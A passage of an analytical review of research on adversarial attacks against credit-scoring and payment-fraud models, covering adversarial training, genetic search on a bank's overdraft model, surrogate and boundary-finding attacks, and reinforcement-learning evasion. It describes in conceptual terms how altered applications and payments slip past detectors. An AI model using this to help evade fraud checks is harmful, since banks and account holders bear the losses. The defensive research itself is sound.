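On IEEE-CIS, the same limit cut the successes from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the features a model relies on overlap with those an attacker can change. A loan applicant can choose or state the loan amount, income, purpose and term, and the Lending Club model evidently weighted such features heavily. An online thief controls some payment details but not the risk indicators that the payment platform calculates, and the IEEE-CIS model seems to have relied mainly on features like those.

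PR-AUC, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model ranks rare bad cases above good ones, shows the same contrast. On IEEE-CIS, the network's PR-AUC was 0.433 without an attack. It fell to 0.079 when the attack obeyed the rules but could change any feature, and to 0.412 when it could change only mutable features. On Lending Club data, it fell from 0.308 to 0.105 whether or not the attack was limited to mutable features. A random ranking would score about 0.20 on those loans, since 20% of them defaulted. The attacked model scored lower because it tended to rank defaulters as safer than borrowers who repaid.

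The explanation fits the results, but Zeng and colleagues inferred it from the successful attacks and did not separately measure how much each model relied on mutable features. It also gives lenders another reason to verify income, because checking payslips reduces the overlap without retraining the model.

Zeng and colleagues count any changed decision as a success, so the 2,832 successes may include good loans that the attack got refused as well as bad loans that it got approved. Some of the changes to applications may also be honest. An applicant who asks for 9,000 instead of 10,000 receives 9,000 and has less to repay, which could make default less likely. The experiment assumes that the loan's outcome stays the same, but only a false income or purpose clearly leaves the real loan unchanged.

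The payment results have a different weakness. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can move a category from (1, 0, 0) only to something like (0.9, 0.1, 0), which the repair turns back into (1, 0, 0). By this arithmetic, the attack can never change a payment's category, although a thief might find that easy. The small counts for IEEE-CIS and Sparkov may therefore be too low.

Zeng and colleagues also ran Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs no gradient and so works on all three models. On Lending Club data, they report that it changed 2,797 decisions by the neural network, 2,836 by the ensemble and only 290 by XGBoost. The low count for XGBoost may mean that lenders' decision-tree models are harder to attack, or only that Square Attack was weak. On the CCFD card data, Square Attack left XGBoost with a PR-AUC of 0.774, while another black-box attack, HopSkipJump, reduced it to 0.002. HopSkipJump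 took a lot of computation, so they used it only for a partial check.

How invalid records were treated affected which model looked best under Square Attack. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first when all altered records counted and last after invalid ones were filtered out, while XGBoost went from last to first. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack on XGBoost with rules enforced, so they have no result for it comparable to the neural network's 2,832.

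### Training on altered records

The obvious defence is adversarial training. Before the model goes into use, the developer alters training records as an attacker would, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. For example, a defaulter's record altered to look creditworthy still carries the label "default".

Zeng and colleagues compared this with clipping, a simple input check. Their version moves any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. The table gives the neural network's PR-AUC under attack. The attacker could change only mutable features, except on CCFD, where the attack was unrestricted.

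| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets with rules. On Lending Club data, it restored the model's score to about 0.308, the undefended network's score without an attack, though that score was not strong. Clipping did not help on Lending Club and lowered scores on the other datasets. Clipping only changes extreme values, but this attack moves each figure by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so most altered values stay far inside the limit. Clipping also changes legitimate records with unusual values, which may explain some of the lower scores on payments data, where an extreme value can be a real sign of fraud.

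The benefit of adversarial training depends heavily on the type of network. In the 2024 tests by Simonetto and colleagues, which combined CAPGD with a search method, adversarial training raised one network's accuracy on attacked Lending Club records from 7.9% to 70.3%, but another's only from 2.4% to 10.4%. The accuracy of a third network, TabNet, on unaltered bad loans fell from 67.4% to zero. A lender would have to test the retrained model on ordinary applications as well as altered ones.

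Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three random seeds may be too few for a dataset with as few frauds as CCFD. They also describe their budget as a basic stress test that does not represent what an attack costs. Changing a stated income by a tenth of a standard deviation may cost a loan applicant nothing, but the same change to the amount charged to a stolen card may mean a smaller purchase and a smaller gain. Attacks with budgets set in money account for this difference.

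### When the attack is not the expected one

A lender that uses adversarial training must choose an attack to train against, but applicants may use a different one. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) at the University of Twente tested what happens when the two attacks differ. They used 396,030 Lending Club loans and three models: a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

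The researchers tried FGSM, PGD and two other attacks. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that will flip a decision, and salt-and-pepper noise sets some features to their lowest or highest values without using a gradient. For each attack, they trained a version of each model on 80% unaltered and 20% altered records. They trained one further version on a mix of attacks, then tested every version against every attack.

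The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The neural network's results were as follows:

| Altered records in training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
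| PGD | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.895 | 0.854 |
| DeepFool | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.853 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| Mixed | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |

The attacks did moderate damage to the undefended network. It identified 77.3% of defaulters without an attack and 69.8% under FGSM, so it would have approved about 930 more bad loans in a test set of 62,600 loans.

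Training against FGSM protected just as well against PGD, which follows the same gradient, but it didn't help against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on that noise helped against it but made the network slightly worse against FGSM and PGD. The network with mixed training did better than the undefended one against all four attacks, though in most cases the best specialised version improved more. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend mixed training for a lender that doesn't know which attacks to expect.

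The scores of 0.95 and above look too good, since the network did better on attacked records than on unaltered ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the mutable features by a fixed amount, and a model trained on such records learns to recognise the shift. Their results also suggest that the attacks altered only the defaulters' records, because the undefended network classified the same 82.5% of good loans correctly with and without FGSM. Any sign of alteration would then identify a bad loan. In practice, applicants who would repay also round up their incomes, and those who lie don't all exaggerate by the same amount, so a lender should expect much less protection. The gain from DeepFool training, from 0.878 to 0.901, is probably more realistic, because DeepFool doesn't leave such a regular pattern.

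Adversarial training with FGSM also reduced the share of defaulters the network caught on unaltered applications, from 77.3% to 68.4%, although the network refused fewer good borrowers. The AUC hardly changed, so the network still ranked applicants about as well as before, and a lender could probably reverse most of the drop in detection by choosing a new cut-off. A lender that kept the old cut-off would approve more bad loans even without an attack.

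The attacks were only partly realistic. The gradient attacks could change annual income, the debt-to-income ratio, the balance owed on credit cards and similar accounts, and the share of available credit in use. A lender would often get the last two from a credit bureau rather than from the applicant. The attacks could also raise income without adjusting the debt-to-income ratio, which is the same kind of contradiction as a wrong instalment. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks do not fully represent such links between figures or the checks that lenders make.

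The Lending Club experiments used a budget of 0.1, as FraudBench did, but it was a tenth of a feature's whole range rather than a tenth of its standard deviation. Incomes in the original file run from zero to $8.7 million. The researchers removed implausible values first, but even if the highest remaining income was $500,000, the attack could have added $50,000 to an applicant's income. FraudBench's budget would allow a change of about $6,200 in the same data.

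An AUC of 0.90 is surprisingly high, because the models that Simonetto and colleagues trained on Lending Club data in 2021 reached 0.72. Their later warning about leaks applies to prepared files like the one the Twente researchers used. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed the date of issue to prevent a leak, but another feature may still have revealed the outcome. A leak could make a model look harder to attack than it is, because the model could rely on a feature that the attack does not change.

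They repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer platform, where the neural network's AUC without an attack was only 0.698. FGSM reduced it to 0.588 and DeepFool to 0.545, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, while salt-and-pepper noise barely affected it. Training against FGSM again produced a suspiciously high score on FGSM, 0.811, and training on noise again gave no protection against gradient attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) used a different set of credit-default records, on which a small gradient attack cut the AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 and raised the expected loss on the loans by about 5%. The AUC fell more on both datasets than on the Twente Lending Club data. This would be expected if the Lending Club data contained a leak, but the datasets and attacks also differ in other ways.

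## Two banks that tested their own systems

Anyone can build a model from Lending Club's published records and attack it, but no lender uses those models to decide real applications. Two studies from 2020 and 2021 came closer to practice because the researchers worked with systems that companies had built for actual use. BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, gave a university team access to its overdraft model. Researchers at Sony attacked a fraud detection system that was already screening real transactions. They did not say who ran it, so the operator may not have been a bank.

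### An overdraft model in Luxembourg

When a BGL BNP Paribas customer makes a payment that would overdraw the account, the bank's payment software sends the request to a scoring model. The model automatically approves requests it rates as safe. If it recommends refusal, an employee reviews the request and may overrule the model. A false approval therefore gets no human review, as with the FHA's TOTAL algorithm.

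In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested how easily altered requests could get past a bank's credit scoring model. The model was a random forest that combined the answers of 500 decision trees. The bank had data on 400,000 requests made over 30 months, with 46 features each. The model was right on 80% of the requests held back from training.

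The researchers assumed that an attacker could change 16 of the 46 features. The other 30 included the bank's own records, such as totals built up over time. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming the real features, so they gave invented examples of similar complexity, such as a debt rate that must equal monthly loan repayments divided by monthly income.

They first tried three existing attacks, two of which used a neural network as a surrogate model. The attacks changed the decision in 17% to 80% of cases, but every altered request broke the bank's rules. Gradient attacks that ignored the rules had the same problem on Lending Club data.

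### Keeping, mixing and mutating

Ghamizi and colleagues therefore built a genetic search, a trial-and-error method modelled loosely on evolution. It began with one refused request and made 40 versions of it, with random values in the 16 mutable features. It then repeated three steps:

1. Compare the versions in pairs and keep the better one of each pair.
2. Mix the survivors' values to produce new versions, which bring the total back to 40.
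3. Mutate the new versions by changing a feature here and there at random.

Mixing can combine two partial improvements. Suppose the invented lender from the first section refuses one version with an income of 2.9 and debts of 24, and another with an income of 2.5 and debts of 18, because their scores of 1.19 and 1.31 are below the 1.386 needed for approval. A new version with the first one's income and the second one's debts scores 1.67, and the lender approves it.

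To decide which version is better, the search needs a single number. Ghamizi and colleagues used a weighted sum of four penalties, where a lower total is better:

total = 2 × p + d + 100 × (1/a) + 1,000 × v

Here p is the model's estimated probability that the request should be refused, d is the distance from the original request, a is the overdraft amount and v measures how badly the request breaks the rules. The researchers scaled these quantities so that they could add them. The search therefore looked for a request that would be approved, differed little from the original, followed the rules and asked for a large overdraft. The amount matters because an approved overdraft of a few euros is worth little to an attacker.

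The weights give priority to the rules, but the search could keep a version that broke them if it was otherwise promising. Such a version might lead to a valid one a few generations later.

### What the search found

Ghamizi and colleagues drew 4,000 requests at random from those the model had correctly refused and ran the search for 10,000 generations on each. They also switched off some of the aims to see which ones mattered. The table shows the share of the 4,000 requests for which each version of the search produced each kind of result.

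| Aims of the search | Obeyed the rules | Changed the decision | Did both | Did both, with an overdraft above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only ("random search") | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules, approval, large overdraft | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules, approval, small change | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |

Only the full search produced valid requests for overdrafts above 1,000 currency units, the minimum the researchers considered relevant. It did so for 8.45% of the starting requests, or about 340 customers.

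Keeping the change small was essential. The original request obeys the rules, so versions close to it have a good chance of obeying them too. Without this aim, the search produced combinations that could not exist. This also explains the first row, where a search whose only objective was to obey the rules never produced a request that did.

The researchers' "random search" was their own method with three of its four aims removed, and nothing kept it near the original request. The comparison is therefore less impressive than it looks, since small random changes to the original request would have been a harder baseline to beat.

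Ghamizi and colleagues also report more than 13,000 successful requests, but these came from the same 340 or so customers. That is about 38 per customer, out of a final set of 40 versions, so many were probably similar. The 8.45% is a better guide to the bank's exposure, and it suggests that most customers' fixed records left an attacker no way to succeed, or at least none that this search could find.

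### Retraining the overdraft model

The researchers next used adversarial training. They retrained the model on 4,000 of the successful requests, labelled as ones to refuse. When they ran the search again from 4,000 new starting points, it found no successful requests.

The researchers described the system as immune to their attack, which is a narrower claim than immunity to all attacks. Within about 200 generations, the successful requests were all for the largest overdraft that the system would authorise. The retrained model may have learned only to refuse requests of that size, in which case an attacker who asked for less might still have got through. The researchers also did not report how the retrained model treated ordinary requests. They proposed running it alongside the original and flagging as suspicious any request that the original approved and the retrained model refused. This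 would limit the harm from the retrained model's mistakes, but somebody would still have to deal with the false alarms.

Later results from the same university were less encouraging. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues developed a more general version of the search that did not aim for a large overdraft, and tried it on Lending Club loans. They allowed the attack to make changes four times as large as those in the training examples.

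| Model and data | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Lending Club | 41.51% | 3.90% |
| Neural network, Lending Club | 97.48% | 85.20% |
| Random forest, malware files | 39.30% | 37.69% |

Retraining worked well for the random forest on loans, the case most like the Luxembourg bank's. It barely helped the random forest on malware. The neural network remained easy to fool, although retraining slowed the attack. The search took about 100 generations to reach a success rate of 84% against the retrained network, compared with 12 against the original.

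Simonetto and colleagues also gave the model extra features calculated from pairs of existing ones. An attacker who changes one figure may then have to change the calculated feature as well. On the Lending Club forest, this alone reduced the attack's success rate to 19.73%, and combining it with retraining reduced it to 0.77%.

A bank also needs time to replace a model. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied a transaction model at BGL BNP Paribas, where a new version typically takes 28 days to pass quality checks and manual validation. Learning whether a past decision was right typically takes another 10 days. A bank that generates its own adversarial examples already knows the correct labels, so it avoids the 10-day wait but still needs the 28 days. Unless it restricts automatic approvals until the new version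 is ready, a weakness could remain exploitable for about a month after the bank finds it.

### Following a boundary from yes and no

The genetic search used the model's probabilities, which an outsider would rarely see. A decision-based attack needs only the model's final decision. It finds the decision boundary, the line between the records a model accepts and those it refuses.

For example, the invented lender refuses the applicant, who earns 2.4 a month and owes 30. It would approve the applicant if they stated no debts, so the boundary lies between debts of 0 and 30. Testing the midpoint each time halves the remaining range.

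| Query | Liabilities stated | Answer | Boundary must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Approve | 0 and 30 |
| 2 | 15 | Approve | 15 and 30 |
| 3 | 22.5 | Refuse | 15 and 22.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | Refuse | 15 and 18.75 |
| 5 | 16.875 | Refuse | 15 and 16.875 |

The true boundary is at about 15.9. The attacker has come within one unit of it in five queries without seeing a score or knowing any of the lender's coefficients.

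With many features, the boundary is a surface, and the attacker also wants to find the point on it closest to the original record. The attacker starts from an accepted record near the boundary and tests small changes to several features. The approvals and refusals indicate how the surface is oriented there. The attacker then moves along the accepted side towards the original record, finds the boundary again and repeats these steps. This method doesn't require a gradient, but it takes many queries because each answer reveals little.

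More recent methods reportedly need far fewer steps. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) report success rates above 95% on public credit card approval records, with at most ten iterations per record, though an iteration can involve more than one query. Their attack also relies on a ranking of how much each feature influences the model, which an outsider who sees only approvals and refusals would not have at the start. All their tests used public benchmark data, not a working lender's system.

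### From 100% to 13.6%

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) adapted three black-box attacks from image recognition to fraud screening. Two, Boundary and HopSkipJump, use only the model's final decision. The third, ZOO, estimates a gradient from how the score changes when the input is changed slightly.

The researchers began with German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications, of which 700 were good risks and 300 bad. They treated the bad ones as frauds and trained an XGBoost model to catch them. The model caught 91% of the bad applications in the test data, or 82 in all. The researchers then used each attack to try to turn those 82 refusals into approvals.

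At first, all three attacks failed every time. The software used a default cut-off of 0.5, as is often done for images, but the researchers had set theirs at 0.192 so that the model would miss few bad loans. An attack that lowered an application's risk score to 0.4 would stop and count as a success, although the model still refused the loan. A lender that tested its own model with that default could have wrongly concluded that the model was secure.

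With the right cut-off, all three attacks succeeded on all 82 applications. They still succeeded after the researchers ruled out impossible values and locked four fields, including age and credit history. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account reduced the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. Cartella and colleagues also reduced the number of altered fields that people commonly check by 16% to 64%, depending on the attack, although no human reviewer took part.

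The 100% success rate means less than it seems to, because the attacks could change 16 of the 20 fields and nothing capped the total size of the change. An attack succeeds if any combination of those 16 answers would get the applicant approved, and there usually is one. Some of the fields should arguably have been off limits. For example, a bank can check its own records for the status of a checking account it holds.

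The model was also poor by commercial standards. Only 42.5% of the applications it refused were bad, which implies it refused about 193 of the 300 applicants in the test set.

The production test was much smaller. Cartella and colleagues trained a surrogate model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted them to the live system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals. It accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without human review.

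The most obvious reason for the difference is that the laboratory attacks could use the target model itself, while in production the researchers had to rely on a surrogate. An input that narrowly passes one model may narrowly fail another. Most of the transactions' scores moved in the right direction but not far enough, which fits this explanation. The surrogate is probably not the whole explanation, because the two tests also used different data, models and rules. To measure fairly how much the surrogate weakened the attack, researchers would need to run both kinds of attack on the same system.

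The 13.6% comes from only 44 attempts, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. Cartella and colleagues also do not say whether the system had refused all 44 transactions in their original form. If it had accepted one or two of them, the alterations account for less of the 13.6%.

It is hard to tell whether a real thief would do better or worse. The researchers assumed that the attacker had the system's training data, which few outsiders could obtain, and a surrogate built without it would probably be a worse imitation. But they expected further work on the attack to raise its success rate. A thief might also accept one success in seven if failed attempts had no consequences, but 38 suspicious transactions would give a fraud team plenty to investigate.

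### Access, queries and rules

The success rates in the two studies measure different things, and the conditions behind them differ at least as much as the results.

| | Luxembourg overdraft model | German Credit model | Sony's production test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack could use | The model's probabilities and the bank's rules | The model's scores or decisions | The training data and a surrogate |
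| Queries to the target, per case | Up to about 400,000 | Not reported | One submission |
| Features open to change | 16 of 46 | 16 of 20 | Undisclosed |
| Rules enforced | Valid values and links between features | Valid values and locked fields | Undisclosed |
| Success | 8.45% of 4,000 | 100% of 82 | 13.6% of 44 |

The figure of 400,000 queries comes from scoring 40 versions in each of 10,000 generations. The search reached the maximum overdraft in 200 generations, but even that would require about 8,000 queries, more overdraft requests than any customer could submit. The search is practical for a bank testing a copy of its own model, since 4,000 cases took about 24 days on part of one server. A criminal would need a stolen copy of the model or a very good surrogate to run it.

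The Luxembourg study set stricter rules for its attacks. The researchers built the links between features into the search, and the bank verified many of the resulting requests. The German Credit attacks kept each field within its permitted values but did not check whether the fields were consistent with one another, so a stated job could contradict a stated length of employment. Some of the 82 approvals might have failed a routine data check.

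The production test was the most realistic in that the altered transactions went through a working system. It is also the hardest to assess, because Sony's researchers disclosed only the final counts to avoid exposing the system's weaknesses. The Luxembourg team published its code with a Lending Club example, but outsiders cannot judge whether a customer could change the 16 features it treated as changeable.

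In both studies, researchers with inside help carried out the attacks. Their success shows that the systems had weaknesses, but neither study observed a criminal exploiting them.

Few other studies help show whether laboratory results hold in production. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, only 15 of 53 studies tested whether adversarial examples made for one model also fooled another, and only 19 tested their attacks against any defence. The reviewers single out the Luxembourg study as an exception because it considered the money a bank would lose, while most others counted only the model's errors.

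## Fraudulent payments shaped to look like the customer's own

The researchers in Luxembourg assumed that an attacker could not change the totals a bank calculates from a customer's past transactions. Payment fraud models depend heavily on these totals because the details of a fraudulent payment may all be accurate. When a thief sends €400 from someone else's account, the amount, time and recipient are real, but the account holder did not order the payment. The bank therefore compares each payment with the customer's past behaviour, whereas a credit model mostly compares an applicant with other borrowers.

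### How one payment changes the next score

The comparison uses aggregated features, which summarise earlier payments. Typical ones are the customer's average amount, the number of payments in the last hour or day, the total sent in a month and whether the recipient is new. The customer submits only the raw payment, and the bank's software computes these features. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the payments company Ant International that looks up the histories of the user, the card and the device and decides within a quarter of a second.

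Each approved payment joins the customer's history and so changes the features computed for the next payment. Suppose a customer made 20 payments averaging €50 in the past month, and a thief then sends three transfers of €400 in a day.

| Transfer | Average of earlier payments (€) | Amount ÷ average | Payments that day | Total that day (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 8.0 | 1 | 400 |
| Second | 67 | 6.0 | 2 | 800 |
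| Third | 82 | 4.9 | 3 | 1,200 |

The third transfer is less unusual in size than the first because the thief's earlier transfers have raised the customer's average, but the number of transfers that day and their total are now more suspicious. Whether the score goes up or down depends on the model.

This also makes the gradient attacks used on loan data hard to carry out. Such an attack might produce a record with two payments that day, a total of €300 and an average of €400. Two payments totalling €300 must average €150, so the thief could not make payments that match the record.

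### Two datasets from one banking group

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, knew of no earlier work that applied adversarial machine learning to bank fraud detection. They used two sets of real online payments from one banking group. The first covered 53,243 customers in 2012 and 2013, and the second covered 58,481 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. The data contained no known frauds, so they added synthetic ones they had designed with banking experts.

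They trained several detectors on the later data up to January and attacked them with simulated frauds in February. Each detector flagged the 1% of payments it found most suspicious, about as many as the bank's staff could inspect.

The simulated thief could see a victim's past payments and send new ones from the account. The thief also had a surrogate model, which the researchers called the Oracle, and submitted only those transfers that the surrogate rated legitimate. They tested four degrees of knowledge:

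| Attacker | Detector's training data | How it calculates features | Its algorithm and settings | Victim's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | No, only older data | No | No | One month |
| Black-box with data | Yes | No | No | Full |
| Grey-box | No, only older data | Yes | No | One month |
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |

The next table shows how much money got through in the scenario with the most at stake, where the thief planned to take €24 million from 320 customers. The last column gives the share of attacked customers for whom the random forest caught at least one fraudulent transfer.

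| Attacker | Random forest (€m) | Neural network (€m) | Logistic regression (€m) | Bank's own system (€m) | Attacks the forest noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 8.1 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 11.7 | 68% |
| Black-box with data | 6.3 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 66% |
| Grey-box | 8.3 | 14.6 | 16.4 | Not tested | 66% |
| White-box | 7.7 | 18.2 | 23.2 | 5.3 | 0% |

Partial knowledge made little difference. The attacker with the detector's own training data stole less than the one with old data, partly because the first attacker's surrogate let through fewer of the planned transfers (60%, compared with 70%). Full knowledge helped, but against the random forest it only helped the attacker avoid detection, not steal more money. An attacker with an exact copy of the forest could drop every transfer it would have caught, which was about two-thirds of those planned.

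The choice of detector mattered more, though some detectors were already weak. On ordinary synthetic frauds, the random forest caught 96%, logistic regression 46%, and the bank's own system, with the settings its analysts had chosen, only 12%. The losses under the last two are therefore weak evidence of the attack's effect. The random forest's results are clearer evidence, because it missed 4% of the ordinary frauds but about 62% of the black-box attacker's transfers.

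The totals probably overstate what a bank would lose. They count every transfer that got through, including those from accounts where the detector caught others. A bank that froze an account at the first alert would have stopped some of these. Carminati and colleagues also consider the attack impractical for most criminals, because bank data are hard to obtain and the risk of discovery is high. A thief with a 32% chance of going unnoticed on each customer would go unnoticed on three out of three about 3% of the time, if the chances were independent.

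### When an attack carries over to another model

Two models trained for the same job on similar data tend to separate good cases from bad in similar places, so a record that passes one often passes the other. How often this happens depends partly on how far the record clears the first model's threshold. Suppose an attacker's surrogate for the invented lender gives debt a weight of −0.07 instead of the lender's −0.08. For the applicant who earns 2.4, the surrogate would approve stated debts of up to 18.2, but the lender would approve only up to 15.9. An application with debts of 17 would pass the surrogate and fail at the lender, while one with debts of 15 would pass both.

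Results can differ much more between types of model. In a separate test, Carminati and colleagues assumed an insider could write aggregated features directly into the bank's system. Two gradient attacks got 98% and 99% of frauds past a neural network, but only 16% of the altered records got past a random forest trained on the same data and features. A change that steadily lowers the network's score may not cross any of the forest's thresholds.

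*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that most altered records that fooled one model also fooled another, whereas such transfer mostly failed in the Italian study. The researchers used the public card payments with anonymised features that FraudBench calls CCFD. Under a gradient attack, the share of frauds that a logistic regression caught fell from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered records that fooled the logistic regression, 34 (94%) also fooled a random forest. The researchers suggest that the two models had learned similar boundaries because they shared training data, but the two models in the Italian study were also trained on the same data.

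The size of the changes may explain more. The attack moved every feature by 2.2 units, which hardly affected a payment of 19.73 but took one anonymised feature from 0.27 to −1.93. The anonymised features are mathematical mixtures of the original data, and no payer can set them directly. The 94% is weak evidence about real card fraud because it comes from only 36 records and from changes that nobody could make. The first author did the work at Constantinople, an Australian company that supported the research. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, treats the transfer of attacks between types of card fraud model as a general weakness, citing an experiment with the same pair of models.

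The attack in the main Italian experiments carried over to the random forest far better than the gradient attacks did. Its surrogate was also a random forest, and it used only transfers that a customer could have ordered.

### What an attack costs and earns

The 2.2 units in the card experiment have no monetary value, so we can't tell from them whether a thief would find the attack worthwhile. Kireev and colleagues instead limit the cost of the changes, and their attacker acts only if the utility (gain minus cost) is high enough. For online payments, the researchers set the gain equal to the payment amount and let the attacker change three features, at assumed costs of $0.10 for the device type, $0.20 for the email domain and $20 for the card type.

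A thief who wants to make at least $50 can spend up to $10 on a $60 payment, which covers the first two changes but not the card. On a $200 payment, the thief can spend up to $150. All three changes cost $20.30, leaving a profit of $179.70.

The researchers attacked three types of model trained on the IEEE-CIS payments. With a budget of $10, they changed the decision on 45% of the payments that the model had classified correctly, on average across the models, and with $30 they changed it on 57%. Since $10 would not buy another card, each success on the $10 budget cost at most 30 cents. The average profit from a successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

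All three features are categorical, and the attack that Zeng and colleagues ran on the same data could not change categorical features. This is another reason to think their count of about four successes was too low.

Kireev and colleagues assume the attacker can test altered records on the model for free, and they average the profit over successful attempts only. They note that an attacker could subtract the expected loss from being caught, which would make many small payments unattractive.

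They also compared two forms of adversarial training. One assumed that the attacker had the same budget for every payment, and the other assumed a larger budget for payments worth more. At the same accuracy, the second left less profit for an attacker who cared about money. In a test on home loans, training with a fixed budget sometimes increased the attacker's profit.

Both forms made the models less accurate on unaltered records. The simplest alternative is to ignore the three features. This makes these attacks impossible, but it lowered accuracy on the payments data from 75.5% to 68.5%. Training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the features was the better choice. A bank also has to estimate a thief's costs, but a lower bound is enough, because a model that resists an attacker who pays $10 for a change also resists one who pays $20.

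### Attackers who learn from refusals

Every payment a card thief tests is itself an attempted fraud, and a refusal may block the card. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, designed an attack that takes this risk into account. They argue that the Italian attack requires too much of a criminal, who has to monitor the victim's account as well as get into it. Their attacker doesn't know the customer's history or the model.

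FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its reward is 1 if a payment passes and 0 if it doesn't. The program has to balance trying new kinds of payment, which may fail, against repeating what has already worked. It controls some features, while others are fixed or hidden.

The researchers tested it on simulated payments and the anonymised card data. The table shows the share of frauds that succeeded, averaged from the first attempt.

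| Data and limits on the attacker | Detector | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, controls every feature | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Simulated, controls every feature | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Simulated, aggregated features hidden | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulated, aggregated features hidden | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |
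| Card data, three-quarters of features out of reach | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Card data, three-quarters of features out of reach | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% |

Aggregated features protected the random forest on the simulated payments. An attacker who could not control them learned almost nothing in 4,000 attempts, and its 28% success rate was not far above the 18% of ordinary frauds that the forest missed. The neural network detected ordinary frauds at much the same rate, but the attacker learned to evade it within the first few hundred attempts. A bank that compared the two models only on past frauds would have had no reason to prefer the forest.

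The difference matters even more if the thief loses a card with each refusal. At a success rate of 24%, the thief would lose 228 cards in the first 300 attempts, compared with 60 at the network's 80%.

Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that their attack wouldn't work on a real system as it stands. It can't handle categorical data, it receives the detector's decisions immediately, and nothing limits how quickly it submits payments. The researchers also balanced the data so that fraudulent payments were as common as legitimate ones. They are now studying detectors that rely mainly on features an attacker can't control or see.

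Real fraudsters also change their approach after a refusal, as the loan officers did. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) examined 2,880 payment histories, including examples of evasion, of slow "account warming" (ordinary-looking activity that builds trust before a fraud) and of legitimate activity that resembled them. In one cluster made up mostly of evasion-type histories, the median gap between a response and the next adjusted attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours elsewhere. But the groups overlapped, and an honest customer whose card fails will often try again at once. Tan, Ma and Zhang point out in *SR-Fraud* (2026), a paper from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, that fraudsters can also adapt before a bank has confirmed which earlier payments were fraudulent.

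### Training with the history recalculated

Adversarial training for a fraud model has to keep each altered payment consistent with its history. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) alter the raw payment, then recalculate every feature that depends on it. In their example, spending on a card totals 1,200 over the last hour, including the current payment of 100. If the attack reduces that payment to 50, the hourly total becomes 1,150.

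The effects of changing a payment's time are harder to calculate, because different earlier payments may then fall within the last hour or day. Recalculating the affected features exactly would be too slow to repeat throughout training, so the researchers trained additional models to estimate them. They left out features that these models estimated badly.

Six of the seven authors worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. Outsiders can't check the results because the data are private. From a dataset of about 180 million card transactions, the researchers used the 34 million made without the physical card. The detector combined many decision trees and used about 250 calculated features. The researchers asked fraud experts how hard each change would be for a criminal and limited the total difficulty of the attacks.

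Detectors were scored on how well they ranked frauds while raising false alarms on no more than 1% of legitimate payments. Moderate attacks reduced the ordinary detector's score by about 30%, and the strongest left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered the score on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. On those figures, the training would be worthwhile only if at least an eighth to a quarter of frauds involved such attacks, or more if the retrained detector also lost some accuracy under attack.

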